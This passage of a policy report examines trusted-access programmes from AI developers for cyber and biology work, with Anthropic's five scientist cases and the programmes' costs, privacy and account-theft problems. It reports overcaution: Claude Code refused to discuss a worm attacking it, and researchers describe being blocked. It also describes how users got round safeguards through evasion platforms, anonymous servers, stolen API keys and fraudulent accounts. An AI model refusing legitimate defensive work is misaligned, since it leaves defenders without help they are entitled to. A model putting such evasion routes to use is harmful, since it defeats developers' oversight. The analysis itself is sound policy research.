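They didn't think a company could separate cybersecurity in the same way, because the main model would probably be capable of cybercrime whatever the company did. They expected the harm to come from making hackers' labour cheaper, so causing $100 million of damage might take more than 100,000 requests, which would give a company more time to notice. But Anthropic's September report describes intruders who, with Claude's help, went from one stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours, so a company can't assume that a serious cyberattack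 will be slow.

The proposal also does not help with open-weight models. Greenblatt and Shlegeris would prevent the release of any open-weight model that made biological weapons substantially easier to build, at least until defences had improved.

### What the laboratories offer

OpenAI and Anthropic now run trusted access programmes, which give vetted users capabilities that the companies withhold from everyone else. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers.

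| Tier | Who can apply | What Claude will help with | Number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking vulnerabilities | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences, and writing exploits | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test critical systems | Testing systems such as power grids, and research on the most severe techniques | Up to 25 |

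Individual applicants need a government ID and may have to take a live photo. Companies that want Red Team Access must provide evidence of their work, such as testers' professional certificates. In-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over each system approves each test. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

Some activities remain off limits in every tier, including extortion, attacks that knock services offline, and any request with a stated malicious intent. Anthropic generally requires participants to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse, although some customers are exempt. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at any time.

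Anthropic has a Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists whose requests Fable still passes to the weaker Opus models. It gives approved professionals access to Mythos with safeguards designed for research and development, and keeps the safeguards on other subjects. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reported that the first participants had enrolled. The company was developing the program with the US government and had not yet opened it to scientists in general.

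One of OpenAI's routes for biologists, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, offers organisations wider use of its main models for purposes such as vaccine development, public health and supervised teaching. Applicants must prove their identity and show that the research fits their institution's mission. If approved, they may use the access only for the activities in their application, and they must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse.

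Access to GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable model for biology, requires a separate application. When the model launched in April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that OpenAI would reserve it for organisations that do legitimate research and have strong security. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, eligible business customers and laboratories at US universities can apply, but a subscription alone is not enough. This is closer to the separate biology service that Greenblatt and Shlegeris proposed, although OpenAI's main models can still do some biology.

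OpenAI also has a cyber programme. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu, a user who enrolled in both companies' programmes, describes them as similar.

### Defenders who can't get help

Both companies acknowledge that their safeguards get in the way of legitimate work. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers. Anthropic warns members of its cyber programme that they may still get refusals for work their tier allows.

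In mid-2026, AppSec Santa (2026), a website about software security, reported that Claude Code had refused to discuss a worm, a self-spreading malicious program, that was attacking Claude Code itself. The refusal included a link to the Cyber Verification Program. On OpenAI's forum, a biologist started a thread called *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, and the replies pointed to OpenAI's trusted access form.

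These accounts show that defenders get blocked, but not how often, or whether the delay left anyone less safe. The worm is the most worrying example, because someone dealing with an attack may not be able to wait for approval. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, but high demand has slowed Red Team reviews.

More precise guards can reduce the number of people who need to apply. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that ordinary users could now use the model to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. The company expected this and other changes to make its cyber safeguards interrupt Claude Code users about 60% less often.

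### Five cases involving scientists

A credential can show that someone is a scientist, but it may reveal little about what they intend. Anthropic's September 2026 report gives five examples involving people whose work could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic wrote that it does "not assert that they intended harm".

| Work | How the user reached Claude | What the guards did |
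|---|---|---|
| Funding application for research that could make a mosquito-borne virus more harmful | A platform for life scientists that evaded Anthropic's regional blocks | Blocked the requests |
| Planning research on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Rented US servers and an anonymous email address | Blocked such work on stronger models, which left the user with older, weaker ones |
| Funding application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox | A reseller with more than a dozen customers | Allowed it, because the plan was to weaken a virus |
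| Collecting and redesigning venom toxins, with the stated aim of finding medicines | Access from an unsupported region | Allowed most of it |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Access from an unsupported region | Allowed most of it |

In the two toxin cases, the guards worked as designed. Anthropic had built them to keep novices from making known weapons, but these users were experts working on new molecules. Anthropic concluded that guards can't be used to reliably determine a user's intent in such specialised work, and that trusted access programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities.

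But these users had many of the credentials that an access programme would check. They were working scientists, and several had state funding or belonged to a credible institution. A programme that required only a passport and proof of a research post might have admitted some of them. The main marks against them were the country they worked in, the way they hid their access and, in one case, a link to a military institute.

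Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, asked outside experts about the cases. Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological defence at George Mason University, said that nobody could tell from them whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. The diseases were already public health threats, and armies study such diseases to protect their own troops. Koblentz would want to see a researcher's publications, the institution's funding and other evidence that the country had a weapons programme. Someone who hid their access could be doing secret work, or could be a scientist in a blocked country who wanted the best available tool.

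A user's sincere account of their purpose may not be enough to decide whether to grant access either. Anthropic gives the example of the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work, so even a perfect check of their intentions would have found nothing wrong.

Verification is still useful because it identifies someone who can be held responsible. A developer can compare requests with the project it approved, ask the institution about a change of direction, and make it harder for a banned user to return. In the first case, the platform's operator returned within days and later used new subscriptions and identities. Anthropic had argued that access should depend on signals about the account and institution as well as retained data. Accountability is a better reason to combine these than the hope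 that credentials will reveal intent.

The same operator also changed the platform to send refused requests to another company's more permissive model. One company's careful programme therefore does little to stop a user who can get the same help elsewhere.

### How well do the programmes work?

Outsiders have little evidence on whether approved users are safer. In October 2026, *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, found that developers' biological tests had mostly focused on the model versions they release to everyone. Developers had given less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, which can substantially change the risk. GovAI made evaluating these programmes one of its five priorities.

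Testing the public service provides little information about verified users, whose guards are more permissive. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 covered the more capable version but measured only what the model could do. Testing the whole programme would also require checking whether someone could gain access under false pretences and how quickly the company would notice misuse by an approved user. Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggested one such test, in which teams of biologists and language-model specialists would try to make about 50 harmful requests without getting caught.

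### Costs, privacy and stolen accounts

Checking a passport costs little, but judging a laboratory's work takes expert time, and raising prices to cover that expense could exclude the people a programme is meant to help. Companies can pay some of these costs themselves. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model to help governments* reports that OpenAI covers the cost of access to GPT-Rosalind for selected developers of tools such as disease warning systems and vaccines.

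Privacy is harder to reconcile with monitoring. Linking requests to real names creates a record of what each scientist is working on, which would be valuable to a competitor or a government. Wybitul suggests tools that summarise use without exposing individual conversations. Greenblatt and Shlegeris would tell users of powerful models not to expect privacy. Anthropic has developed an arrangement that lets business customers store the records on systems they control and, by default, has them do any human review themselves. That protects trade secrets, but the reviewers then work for the organisation under review. The platform in the first of the five cases had used a service that kept no data so that it could hide what its users were doing.

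Access is also unequal. When Mythos 5.1 launched, only a set of US organisations could use it, and Anthropic said it was working with the US government to include more partners at home and abroad. According to an October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page, the company considers the laws where an applicant operates, including the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Such rules may keep out some attackers, but they also exclude honest researchers because of where they work. Wybitul proposes working with regional authorities and approving people manually where the usual certificates don't exist. That would help scientists who lack the right document, but not those whose country is blocked.

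Even a simple access rule can be hard to apply. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to ERP Today's *Anthropic's Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*, the company disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably check nationality in real time.

An initial check can't show what an approved employee will do later, so insiders are a separate problem. OpenAI asks biology customers to confirm that they review who has access, separate sensitive duties and have a named person responsible for insider threats. For its two higher cyber tiers, Anthropic limits the number of users and asks for background checks and organisation-controlled devices. These measures make misuse harder and narrow the list of suspects, but the companies rely partly on customers' assurances that they have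 carried them out.

Stolen credentials let an attacker skip verification. In one of Anthropic's cyber cases, an intruder used a customer's stolen API key, a code that gives software access to a model, to attack other organisations for about three weeks. Under Defense Access, API keys now expire within seven days, so the intruder would have lost access within a week unless they had stolen another key. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting API keys in that tier and require a login method that resists fake sign-in pages. The higher tiers already work without API keys.

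Attackers also create false identities in bulk. The largest group Anthropic described was 5,380 fraudulent accounts that the Chinese company Moonshot had used to copy Claude's abilities. Anthropic had seen no such copying attempts against Mythos 5, which was available only to vetted users. This is mildly encouraging, although attackers may have preferred models that were easier to reach.

### Restricting access to data

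Developers and researchers can apply the same idea to information outside a model. RAND, a US research organisation, has recommended it for biological data. In *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026), the recommendation's lead author, Steph Guerra, says that legitimate scientists should have tiered access to the datasets most open to misuse. This could keep an attacker from training or restoring a biological model, which the protein experiments showed is cheap when the data is public. But Owens notes that restrictions could slow science, since biologists have long shared data freely. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out that most of the data for future biological models doesn't exist yet, so managing access need not mean withdrawing what scientists already use.

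Microsoft's Paraphrase Project has put this into practice. Its researchers used AI to redesign known toxins on a computer and found that the software DNA suppliers use to check orders missed many of the new versions. The software's developers then improved it. The data could help other defenders, but it could also help someone trying to get past the checks. The researchers therefore left the sensitive material with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit that considers who is asking and why before it releases anything. It divides the material into levels by hazard, so approval for less sensitive data doesn't give access to the rest.
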